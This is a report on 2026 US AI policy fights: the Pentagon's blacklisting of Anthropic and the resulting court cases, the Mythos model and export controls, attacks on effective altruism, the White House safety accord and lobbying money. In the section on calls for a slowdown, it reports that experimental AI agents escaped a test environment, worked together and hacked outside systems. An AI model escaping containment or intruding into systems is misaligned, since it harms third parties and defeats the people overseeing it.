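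| First ruling | March 26: Lin blocked the designation and both social media directives | April 8: the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | August 27: unlawful | September 25: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Next step | Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) expected the government to appeal | October 13: Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |

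The Pentagon's case rested largely on a four-page memorandum by Michael, who warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the military would depend on a "black box controlled by a hostile party". In the California case, Anthropic showed that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it. It could only supply a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test before use. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly build its moral views into a future model. Nobody can rule that out, but the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other company's black-box model.

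The remaining question was trust. Michael had written that the risk grew when Anthropic began acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The First Amendment required the government to show that it would have taken the same steps if Anthropic had refused its terms quietly, and Lin found that it had not shown this. She cited Hegseth's words about effective altruism as evidence that he was punishing the company for its opinions, so his attack on the movement contributed to his loss in the case. She also noted that on March 4, a day after Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a risk, Michael had emailed Amodei about a new contract and written "we are very close here".

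Lin found other faults with the designation. The 2010 law deals with adversaries who might sabotage a system, and it requires the secretary to find that no milder measure would work. The record described no milder measure that he had considered. The law also gave him no power to stop contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work. Anthropic lost only a claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers and some claims against individual agencies.

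The D.C. Circuit majority, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, gave Hegseth more latitude. They held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). They reasoned that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, and they rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims. Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

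The majority's argument is a stronger reason not to buy Claude than to apply a label that Congress created with sabotage in mind. A military that wants to use AI for everything the law permits can reasonably avoid a supplier that objects to some of those uses, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose whichever supplier it liked. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a technology trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, called the ruling troubling because it leaves contractors less certain about what might get them excluded.

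Lin's ruling did not affect the second designation, so Michael could say afterward that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. Her ruling still blocks the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. In its petition to the full D.C. Circuit, Anthropic argues that the panel's decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not acted on the petition by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would agree to rehear the case. Morse based the prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings for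 the executive.

### Why Mythos alarmed officials

On April 7, while both lawsuits were under way, Anthropic announced a model called Mythos. The company said the model was better than human experts at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It gave access only to selected customers and set up Project Glasswing, in which companies including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase would use Mythos to find flaws in important software before attackers did.

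The danger came from ordinary progress in coding. As Sacks explained on his podcast, a model better at finding bugs is also better at finding the ones attackers can use and at combining several into a working attack. Banks, power companies and government agencies rely on much of the same software, so a single unknown flaw can expose many of them at once. Defenders have to find and repair as many flaws as they can, because attackers need to find only one.

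Some people in the industry suspected a marketing ploy. Sacks had spent months accusing Anthropic of scaremongering and still spoke of its "Chicken Little routine", but he said people should take this warning seriously and called it "more on the real side". Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos and judged it a "step up" from models that were already improving fast. *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (Boak and O'Brien, 2026) also reports that Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, predicted that other companies would have similar systems within months and that Chinese open-weight models would match them within another 12 to 18 months.

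Clark's prediction implied that the government needed Mythos to protect its own systems and had limited time to repair them before anyone could download a similar model. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was worried about what Mythos could do to the financial sector. On April 17 Amodei met senior White House officials, seven weeks after Trump had said of Anthropic that the government would "not do business with them again!" News reports around then said that the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA had begun deploying Mythos, and Lin later cited these dealings as evidence that officials did not think Anthropic was a saboteur. Hostility to the company persisted elsewhere in the administration, which removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as head of CAISI in April.

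### Sacks steps back

Sacks had already left his post as White House AI adviser in March. He had served as a special government employee, and he most likely left because federal law limits that temporary status to 130 days of work a year. He joined the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which does not run policy. His colleague Sriram Krishnan was preparing to leave by the end of June.

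Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* describes who took over. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, a political strategist who had not usually dealt with AI, listened to Bessent's concerns and helped reopen talks with Anthropic. Bessent did not oversee AI testing, but banks and infrastructure companies trusted him, and Amazon took its concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models to him. One source called him "the more reasonable actor" compared with Hegseth. He clashed with national cyber director Sean Cairncross, who thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross was moving too slowly.

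Power therefore moved from technology investors to officials who would have to respond to any cyberattack on the banks. None of these officials had a known connection to effective altruism.

Sacks still had considerable influence. Trump was due to sign an order on advanced AI on May 21 but rejected the draft a few hours beforehand, reportedly because Sacks had raised concerns. The version he signed on June 2 was weaker, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council also kept pushing for Sacks's policies inside the White House, including the preemption of state AI laws.

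### The June order

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), dealt mostly with cybersecurity. It directed agencies to strengthen their own networks and to set up a Treasury-led clearinghouse where government and industry could find software flaws and coordinate repairs.

Section 3 set up the review of new models in three steps:

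1. Agencies would develop a classified test of how well models could hack. The director of the NSA would decide which ones were good enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer could ask whether a model it was working on was covered. If so, it could give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" received the model.
3. The developer and the government would then choose those partners together, so that they could use the model to protect critical infrastructure before its wider release.

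Companies could decline all of this. The order stated that nothing in the section authorised "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contrasted Biden's "top-down regulatory approach" with the administration's cooperation with industry, and said the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers".

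The order did not go far beyond what companies were already doing, since several had agreements to let CAISI test their models before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found some of the order's tasks similar to those in Biden's, but described the new order as continuing a shift from AI safety towards security. The service also identified the main weakness of a voluntary scheme, which is that a major developer might not take part.

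### Two models withdrawn

Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department used another tool, export controls, to stop foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter imposing the ban. Fable was the version for the general public, according to a Brennan Center (2026) analysis that calls the ban "chaotic".

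Anthropic withdrew both models from all users, not only foreign citizens. American export law can treat giving a foreign citizen access to controlled technology as an export, even if that person is in the United States. A company that serves millions of people over the internet can't easily check each user's citizenship, so a ban on foreign users can in practice become a ban on everyone.

The administration was acting on security fears, but it did not publish a standard that the models had failed. In *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix 2026), one expert called the episode "further evidence of the need for a regulatory system" that would give companies more stability. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* agreed with Anthropic that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but called this intervention "the worst version"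 of a licensing regime because it was arbitrary and came after the fact. The article also raised the suspicion that officials were not very frightened of the model and were continuing their feud with Anthropic.

That suspicion was reasonable after February, but OpenAI soon faced restrictions too. On June 26 it confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a few government-vetted organisations. According to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI said this was the best way to work towards wider access, but that such a process should not become "the long-term default". Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took the news as an answer to the question of whether the government had singled Anthropic out. However, OpenAI negotiated a slow release, while Anthropic had to withdraw models that customers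 were already using.

Anthropic's models returned on July 1, after 19 days.

### Did this amount to licensing?

On June 26, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the order as having set up an involuntary system of advance approval. The left-leaning Center for American Progress, though well to the foundation's left, reached a similar conclusion in August. Its *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called the framework voluntary "in name only". In October, Conner (2026) also argued that the administration had created a de facto licensing system, in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*.

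Their argument depends on how the order and the export controls work together. On paper a developer may skip the review, but after June 12 every developer knew that the Commerce Department could take a model away from its customers overnight, so the safest course was to get the government's agreement first. If companies dare not release a model without approval, the review affects them much as a legal licensing requirement would.

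The administration denies that it licenses AI, and that is true of the order itself. Just Security points out that the president could not lawfully have created a compulsory permit without a statute, and that the order cites none. However, the disclaimer states only that nothing "in this section" authorises licensing, so it does not limit what Commerce may do under export law. Officials could argue that two interventions in one month were emergency measures against a real danger, and the return of Anthropic's models gives that argument some support.

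The critics are right about the pressure on developers, but "licensing" suggests more order than there was, because a proper licensing system would tell companies what they had to do. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes what existed in June as a series of case-by-case interventions without clear rules. The administration reportedly completed its framework in early August but was still keeping it secret when AI companies signed the White House accord in September. Conner noted that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, who had seen it, or whether a company that took part could still share its models with foreign governments.

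Critics had treated Biden's 2023 order as proof that effective altruists had captured the government. His powers over new models look modest beside the ones Trump's officials used:

| | Biden's order, 2023 | Trump administration, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those trained with more than 10^26 operations, a published figure | Those that a classified test shows to be good at hacking |
| What developers do | Report training plans, security measures and test results | Give the government early access to the model |
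| Is it compulsory? | Yes | No, according to the order |
| Power to stop access | None | None in the order, but Commerce used export controls |
| Legal basis | Defense Production Act | No statute cited for the review; export law for the June 12 directive |

Biden's order was broader in one respect, since it covered biological and other weapons as well as hacking. His officials also used export law in the AI diffusion rule, but that rule let foreign customers use any American model over the internet. Lutnick's letter prohibited such use of Mythos and Fable.

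These events make the critics' reading of 2023 harder to sustain. Trump's officials had already recommended in the AI Action Plan that frontier models be tested, and they wanted testing more once a model could hack banks. Anthropic's warnings about Mythos clearly influenced them, but the company was also the first to lose its products. The technology industry had campaigned against Biden-style regulation, but by the end of June some in the industry were yearning for it, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

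## The White House campaign against effective altruism, September to October 2026

In September 2026 the heads of the four biggest AI companies asked for slower development of their own technology. President Trump called the fears behind the request a hoax, and his officials blamed them on effective altruism. By the end of the month, Trump had signed a safety agreement with all four companies.

### The calls for a slowdown

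The calls followed a summer of AI accidents. Wang's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (2026) recounts that on July 21, OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that more than 1,200 experimental OpenAI agents had escaped from a closed testing environment and broken into outside systems. Transformer reported that investigators found the agents had worked together as a "collective". Anthropic also admitted that its agents had hacked other companies. A week after OpenAI's disclosure, about 1,300 employees of American AI labs signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to slow the "frontier of automated AI development".

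In early September, Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, published a warning about AI that drew more than 100 million views on X in a day, according to the newsletter Obsolete. On September 12, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI called for a slowdown. Amodei warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months (Berkowitz, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, 2026). Elon Musk of xAI supported the call (Wheatley, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, 2026), and so did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. All four labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026).

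Effective altruism doesn't explain this agreement well. A board whose outside directors had EA ties dismissed Altman in 2023, and OpenAI later fought SB 1047, which EA-funded groups sponsored. A commercial motive is easier to imagine, because market leaders may gain if everybody agrees to stop racing. There was also a plain safety reason. Researchers told NPR that the companies were racing to build more autonomous systems while safety fell behind (Huo, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*).

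David Sacks, by then an outside adviser to Trump, replied that Altman and Amodei could control the pace of AI without a regulatory framework. They could slow down their own companies, but a company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, which is the usual argument for a rule that applies to every company.

### Trump's "hoax" posts

Trump spent that weekend at his family's golf resort in Ireland, where he told reporters that he did not want to fall behind China. On Monday, September 14, he wrote in a series of Truth Social posts that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Scribner, 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*). He mocked Amodei for pretending to be a "perfect little angel" and added, "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" His administration had already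 used its power over Anthropic in June, when the Commerce Department forced the company to withdraw two models.

In another post, Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026) reports that he listed the fear of AI "destroying Humanity" as a hoax, alongside the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. Vice President Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson backed him, while Democrats called on Congress to act.

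Trump's question does not fit the charge of regulatory capture. Sacks had argued for a year that Anthropic wanted regulation because it would profit from it, whereas Trump assumed that the rules would ruin the companies asking for them. The same rule could help one company and bankrupt another, but Trump was writing about the industry's leaders in general and did not explain what they stood to gain.

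He also wrote that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and that only China was happy about it. But China's Foreign Ministry criticised the calls for a slowdown that same day, and its spokesman complained of "fear-mongering".

Later on Monday, Nvidia's Jensen Huang was giving a live interview in Los Angeles at a conference run by Sacks's podcast, *All-In*, when Trump called. Huang put him on speakerphone, and Trump told thousands of executives and investors that "the robots will not be taking over". Basu (2026) notes in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Sacks and his co-hosts had suggested the previous week that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" connected with the election season and competition from open-source AI.

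A later article, *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026), traces much of Trump's AI policy to people around the All-In podcast. Sacks co-chaired the president's science council, whose members included Marc Andreessen and Sacks's co-host David Friedberg. White House spokesman Kush Desai responded that Trump "has always listened to a variety of opinions". The timing suggests that Trump picked up the idea of a manufactured panic from Sacks, but Trump had already used the word "hoax" for climate change and the cost of living.

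A hoax requires somebody who knows the story is false. The break-ins had happened, and the companies had disclosed them even though this somewhat hurt their reputations. In the leaked prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic also warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies protect themselves in a prospectus by naming every risk they can think of, so this is only modest evidence of sincerity. None of this shows that AI will destroy humanity, and Trump could reasonably have called the fears exaggerated, but he had much less basis for calling them fake.

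### Effective altruism as the named enemy

The Defense Department posted its slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X that week, adding that the United States would "continue to be AI DOMINANT!" It used the account of the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, who is also an under secretary. Michael had led the failed negotiations with Anthropic over military use of Claude. He said on Fox News that effective altruism and the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian", Scribner reported.

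*Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, September 17, 2026) described the administration as casting effective altruists as the enemy. Michael's office was clearly one source of the campaign. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) includes Pete Hegseth in the "chorus" of officials attacking the movement, but the words it quotes from him match what he wrote in February about Anthropic's contract.

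Effective altruists were a convenient target. Forlini cites a 2024 survey by the movement's online forum, in which 70% of members leaned left, 75% were white and nearly 69% were male, with an average age of 32. Some effective altruists have argued for open borders. Forlini thinks opponents of regulation attacked this small group to discredit a much wider public anxiety before it led to legislation. That seems likely, because officials said far less about the philosophy of Musk or Hassabis, who had asked for the same slowdown.

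Friendly commentators also tied the safety argument to party politics. Doescher (2026) wrote in *Trump understands the real risk is if AI isn't powerful enough* that Democrats had "marched in lockstep" behind the leaders of the AI labs. According to Basu, people inside the labs feared that the public would come to hear any warning about catastrophic risk as an attack on Trump.

### The memo on Amodei

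In the week of September 21, a memo on effective altruism began circulating in the White House. Curi and Caputo obtained a copy for *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (2026) and reported that its author was a political adviser to Trump who did not work at the White House. The adviser wrote that the movement had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and that it put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families" and hypothetical future people over the living.

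This is a hostile summary of positions that some effective altruists do hold. Many count a stranger abroad as equal to a neighbour, some worry about the suffering of farmed shrimp, and longtermists give weight to people who do not exist yet. Counting foreigners equally is not the same as preferring them, but it does conflict with "America First".

Under the label "The Anthropic knot", the adviser also named Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among the people who "built" the EA network. Some of the connections are real. Daniela Amodei is married to Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy when it made AI a priority. Anthropic's early investors included Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and FTX, and some of its early staff also had EA ties.

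These ties don't make Amodei a founder of effective altruism, though Trump's allies have portrayed him as one. Forlini traces the movement, which predates Anthropic's founding in 2021, to the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill. In 2009 they started Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities.

People at Anthropic have distanced themselves from effective altruism. Daniela Amodei told *Wired* in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology." Amanda Askell, an early employee who helps write the principles that guide Claude, said it was "not a theme of the organization". Dario Amodei has said in interviews that he is not a member of the movement. These statements are mostly about the label, which people can reject while still sharing many of the ideas, and they do not change who invested in the company or who joined it first. Anthropic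 was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a commercial reason to avoid association with an unpopular movement.

The rest of the memo is mostly guilt by association. The adviser brought up abortion, veganism and civil rights for "digital minds" without linking any of them directly to Amodei, and also mentioned Bankman-Fried. Even the documented ties can't explain why Anthropic wanted a slowdown, since companies without the same ties wanted one too.

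People close to the administration gave Curi and Caputo a simpler reason for disliking Anthropic, which they thought employed too many Democrats and former Biden officials. Months earlier, White House officials had advised against a meeting between Amodei and Trump because, one of them said, "Dario's a little too weird". Effective altruism also had critics outside Trump's circle, including a Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company and called the movement's beliefs "crazy" and "dangerous".

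### The Stanford Review's investigation

On October 29 the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, published Wang's article, which alleged a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. Wang argued that they had exploited the Hugging Face incident, the employees' letter and Coxon's resignation.

The article's best evidence is that people with EA ties helped to organise the letter, the first mass appeal after the incident. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, gave it organisational support. Encode had helped to draft SB 53, and its backers, according to Wang, include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a large donor to AI safety. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, spoke at an EA conference in 2016 and was later a director of Longview Philanthropy.

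Several of Wang's other links are loose:

- Longview received $17.9 million from FTX's charitable fund, but that fund collapsed in 2022, and Hedley's time as a director began in 2024.
- Steven Adler, Guidelight's other leader, had worked at the Roots of Progress Institute, which exists to promote technological progress and is an odd place to look for a campaign to slow it.
- Adler also gave money to a political committee financed mostly by Public First, which Wang describes as primarily funded by Anthropic, although by its head's account it had large donors before Anthropic.
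- Anthropic ranks first among contributors to the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte and second for the Democrat Ted Lieu, both of whom introduced AI bills two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Federal law bars companies from giving to candidates, so rankings of this kind add up donations from employees and company PACs.

A "premeditated" effort would need a plan that existed before July 21. Wang shows that advocates were well prepared to use the crisis, but not that they helped cause it. OpenAI, whose agents caused the crisis, had subpoenaed Encode a year earlier and had no obvious reason to help it. Lieu said he introduced his AI Kill Switch Act because of the incident.

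Before Wang's article appeared, the newsletter Obsolete had dismissed the idea that Coxon's warning was part of a fake grassroots campaign. It argued that if such a campaign could get 100 million views in a day, the AI industry would have a much better image. This is a reasonable point about why the message spread, but the message's popularity doesn't show whether anyone helped Coxon plan it.

In September Nomani and Mizell (2026) reported in *China 'throwing gasoline on the fire' in AI data centers race* that two House Republicans, Jason Smith and John Moolenaar, wanted the Internal Revenue Service to investigate China-linked funding. The congressmen alleged that the Chinese Communist Party was using tax-exempt groups and social media to turn Americans against data centres. Their allegation resembled Trump's claim about a conspiracy that pleased China, but they were not seeking an inquiry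 into EA donors. Moolenaar supported the kind of chip controls that Nvidia had blamed on "doomers".

### The White House accord

On September 29 Trump hosted technology executives for lunch and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. The six companies that signed the accord were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

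In a one-page pact, the companies accepted "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside auditors and independent oversight by the board. The auditors would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said the companies had agreed to develop "robust internal controls". The companies also promised to work to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters story.

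The accord is voluntary, but Trump called it "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". The text refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", so Congress could still go further. Trump also said he was considering a 10-person board to police the safety of AI tools, but did not say who might sit on it. Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start". Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, thanks to Trump's leadership. The same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

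Trump signed the accord 15 days after calling the fear of AI a hoax. He could reconcile the two because "hoax" referred to the idea that AI would take over the world or destroy humanity, while the accord deals with hacking and products that misbehave. The accord also created no new law, which fit his claim that a strong president already had enough power over the companies.

The distinction is thin, though. Agents that escape from a test and attack other companies are a small example of the loss of control that safety researchers warn about, and an auditor who checks whether a system does what its designers intended is looking for the same problem. According to Transformer, a similar draft order, on self-regulation by frontier developers, had circulated in the White House over the summer, before the September posts, and then stalled. The hacking incidents and the approaching midterms probably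 helped revive the idea.

Amodei signed five days after Axios published the memo about him. If Trump's advisers had believed that Anthropic belonged to a dangerous cult, they probably would not have trusted it to police itself. The attacks on effective altruism make more sense as a way to discourage new laws.

On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). Clayton also took over the White House's AI portfolio (DiMolfetta, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, 2026). Chamath Palihapitiya, another host of *All-In*, had also been mentioned for that job.

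## Was it capture? Money, staff and access

The memo on Dario Amodei, the Stanford Review's article and David Sacks's posts all drew on lists of who had funded, hired or married whom. Many of the entries are accurate. How much they prove depends on how large the network was and how much money and access its opponents had, and public records document both fairly well.

### What the donors gave

Coefficient Giving is by far the biggest donor to AI safety. Its public database lists 226 grants in 2025, worth about $400 million, from its funds for AI and catastrophic risks. Its AI giving could reach $1 billion in 2026. In 2025 Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, moved about $60 million, and Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund moved about $35 million. Including a few smaller funds, the 2025 total was a little over $500 million, though this counts some money twice because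 the funds give to one another. Nirit Weiss-Blatt's estimate of more than $1 billion over about a decade relied heavily on one cryptocurrency gift, but it is probably too low now.

Only part of this money could have gone toward capturing US policy. The total also covers research on how models work and training for new researchers. The governance grants are not limited to US policy either, since Coefficient Giving accepts applications for them from anywhere in the world and also supports technical work and international coordination. The published totals do not list spending on US policy separately.

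Adding up individual grants gives a minimum for the total funding. RAND received $16 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023. Horizon received $2.9 million in seed funding from Open Philanthropy and, in 2023, $11.8 million from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, according to the Washington Examiner. That makes $30.7 million for two institutions, or $27.8 million if the second Horizon figure includes the first. The total must be much higher, because it would also include funding for think tanks such as CSET and CNAS and the lobbying share of the Center for AI Safety's $12 million. In summer 2026 Coefficient Giving was also hiring its own staff for US AI policy in Washington.

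The accusers are right that a few donors paid for much of the policy work on AI risk, but wrong when they count all spending on AI safety as money for persuading the government.

### Horizon's fellows

By autumn 2025, Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, according to the Examiner. Others went to the Defense Department, the Commerce Department, the White House, and think tanks including RAND and the conservative Heritage Foundation. A Horizon advertisement reposted by the job site Rise also lists the Senate Commerce Committee, the House Energy and Commerce Committee, the Energy Department and the federal cybersecurity agency. Senators of both parties hosted funded fellows in 2023, and Jim Banks, a Republican, hosted one later.

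The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets nonprofits pay these salaries. Horizon told the Examiner that its fellows' work is "entirely driven by their host organization". The host's control is a safeguard, but it is weaker than Horizon's statement suggests because a busy office often relies on its only specialist to explain what the choices are.

The Examiner's best evidence concerns chip policy. Horizon's profiles describe a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee who worked on "supporting export controls", and another at the Bureau of Industry and Security who studied whether such controls could reduce combined AI and biological risks. Both received offers to stay in government. Banks had a Horizon fellow while his office and Elizabeth Warren's were writing letters together about Nvidia's dealings with China, and he later introduced the GAIN AI Act. The Examiner asked Banks's office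 whether the fellow had helped shape the bill and got no answer.

That is suggestive, but it would not be surprising if the fellow had helped with the bill, since that is part of a fellow's job. Banks defended the bill as an "America First" measure and had plenty of reasons to want it. The fellow matters to the capture charge only if Banks took a position he would otherwise have rejected.

Some fellows don't share the funder's outlook. A person close to Horizon told the Examiner that several were sceptical of effective altruism or of export controls. An anonymous source friendly to the institute is weak evidence, but the paper also notes that some fellows have published essays attacking apocalyptic arguments about AI and opposing burdensome regulation. This suggests that the donor wasn't trying to plant believers in Congress.

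Horizon's influence can last longer than a fellowship. It advertises that more than 90% of its alumni, who number in the dozens, moved into full-time roles. Other, larger programmes also lead to permanent jobs. TechCongress, which places technologists in congressional offices, had sent 130 fellows to Capitol Hill by December 2025, and 35 of them had become permanent staff there, according to its *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025). Outside money for congressional expertise is therefore fairly normal. Horizon is unusual because its largest known donors hold definite views about the subject its fellows work on.

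### Matheny, Anthropic and Biden's officials

Jason Matheny is the accusers' best example, because he was running RAND and serving as an Anthropic trustee when RAND helped draft Biden's order. The Examiner adds that he once sat on Horizon's advisory board, and that Horizon's co-founder and its senior director for programmes had both worked at CSET, the think tank Matheny founded.

In October 2023 Matheny told an internal RAND meeting that its analyses had "informed new export controls" and a major White House action due the following week. RAND's drafts for the order support his claim, although heads of think tanks have every reason to exaggerate their influence to their own staff. He should have given up the Anthropic position before RAND started drafting.

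Anthropic's ties to effective altruist donors are closer than its founders' remarks about the movement suggest. Tallinn led the company's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz also invested in it. Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei and formerly led Open Philanthropy, joined the company in 2025. A legislator hearing warnings funded by these donors would reasonably want to know about such ties.

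Anthropic also hired people who had made Biden's AI policy, including Tarun Chhabra from the White House and Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the AI Safety Institute. Kelly's institute had announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on the same day, so the Anthropic agreement doesn't by itself suggest special treatment.

These moves all came after the officials had left office. An official may favour a company in the hope of a job later, which is why people worry about revolving doors, but the accusers haven't identified a favour that Chhabra or Kelly did for Anthropic. The hires give the company people who know how the agencies work and whom to call. They also lost it some goodwill, since Trump's staff complained that Anthropic employed too many Democrats.

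### Lobbying by the companies

Companies must file quarterly reports of their federal lobbying spending. Issue One, a group that campaigns against money in politics, gives the 2025 totals for Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI in *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*. Axios gives Anthropic's in *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The figures for early 2026 come from Tech Oversight and from Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026).

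| Company | 2025 | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.29 million | $7.1 million | Nearly $6 million |
| Nvidia | $4.95 million | $1.3 million | $1.25 million |
| Anthropic | About $3.1 million | $1.6 million | $1.97 million |
| OpenAI | $2.99 million | $1 million | $1.2 million |

*Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta spent another $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, more than any other big technology company. But spending by the newer lobbyists grew much faster. Nvidia spent $640,000 in 2024 and nearly eight times as much in the year it fought the GAIN AI Act. Anthropic's quarterly spending was $360,000 at the start of 2025 and had risen more than fivefold by the middle of 2026.

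Andreessen Horowitz spent $950,000 on lobbying in 2023 and $1.8 million in 2024, according to American Bazaar. It reported $650,000 in the first quarter of 2025 and $790,000 in the second (Axios, 2025), then $1.3 million in the third (Axios, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*, 2025), for a total of about $2.7 million in nine months. Sequoia Capital, another large venture firm, had reported only $120,000 by the middle of that year. None of these figures measures lobbying on AI alone, because some of Andreessen Horowitz's money went on cryptocurrency and tax, and some of Meta's went on children's safety.

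Lobbying reports list the subjects a company lobbied on but not the positions it took. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter names seven lobbyists, who contacted both houses of Congress, the White House, Commerce and the Treasury. Its subjects include the Chip Security Act, the MATCH Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act, Anthropic's "supply chain risk" dispute with the Pentagon, and the AI diffusion rule, which the Commerce Department had stopped defending more than a year earlier.

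POGO, the watchdog whose staff had criticised Horizon's fellowships, found in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million between July and September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. POGO evidently counts more spending than Issue One does, since its growth rate implies about $6.1 million for the previous quarter, when Issue One's figures add up to $4.4 million.

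Brendan Steinhauser, whose Alliance for Secure AI wants stricter rules, was wrong when he said in the same article that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Anthropic wants more regulation than most of the industry and has outspent OpenAI on lobbying, while Coefficient Giving gave away more in 2025 than the big technology companies spent on lobbying over several years. By October 2026 the super PACs that favour regulation had also become a major force, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

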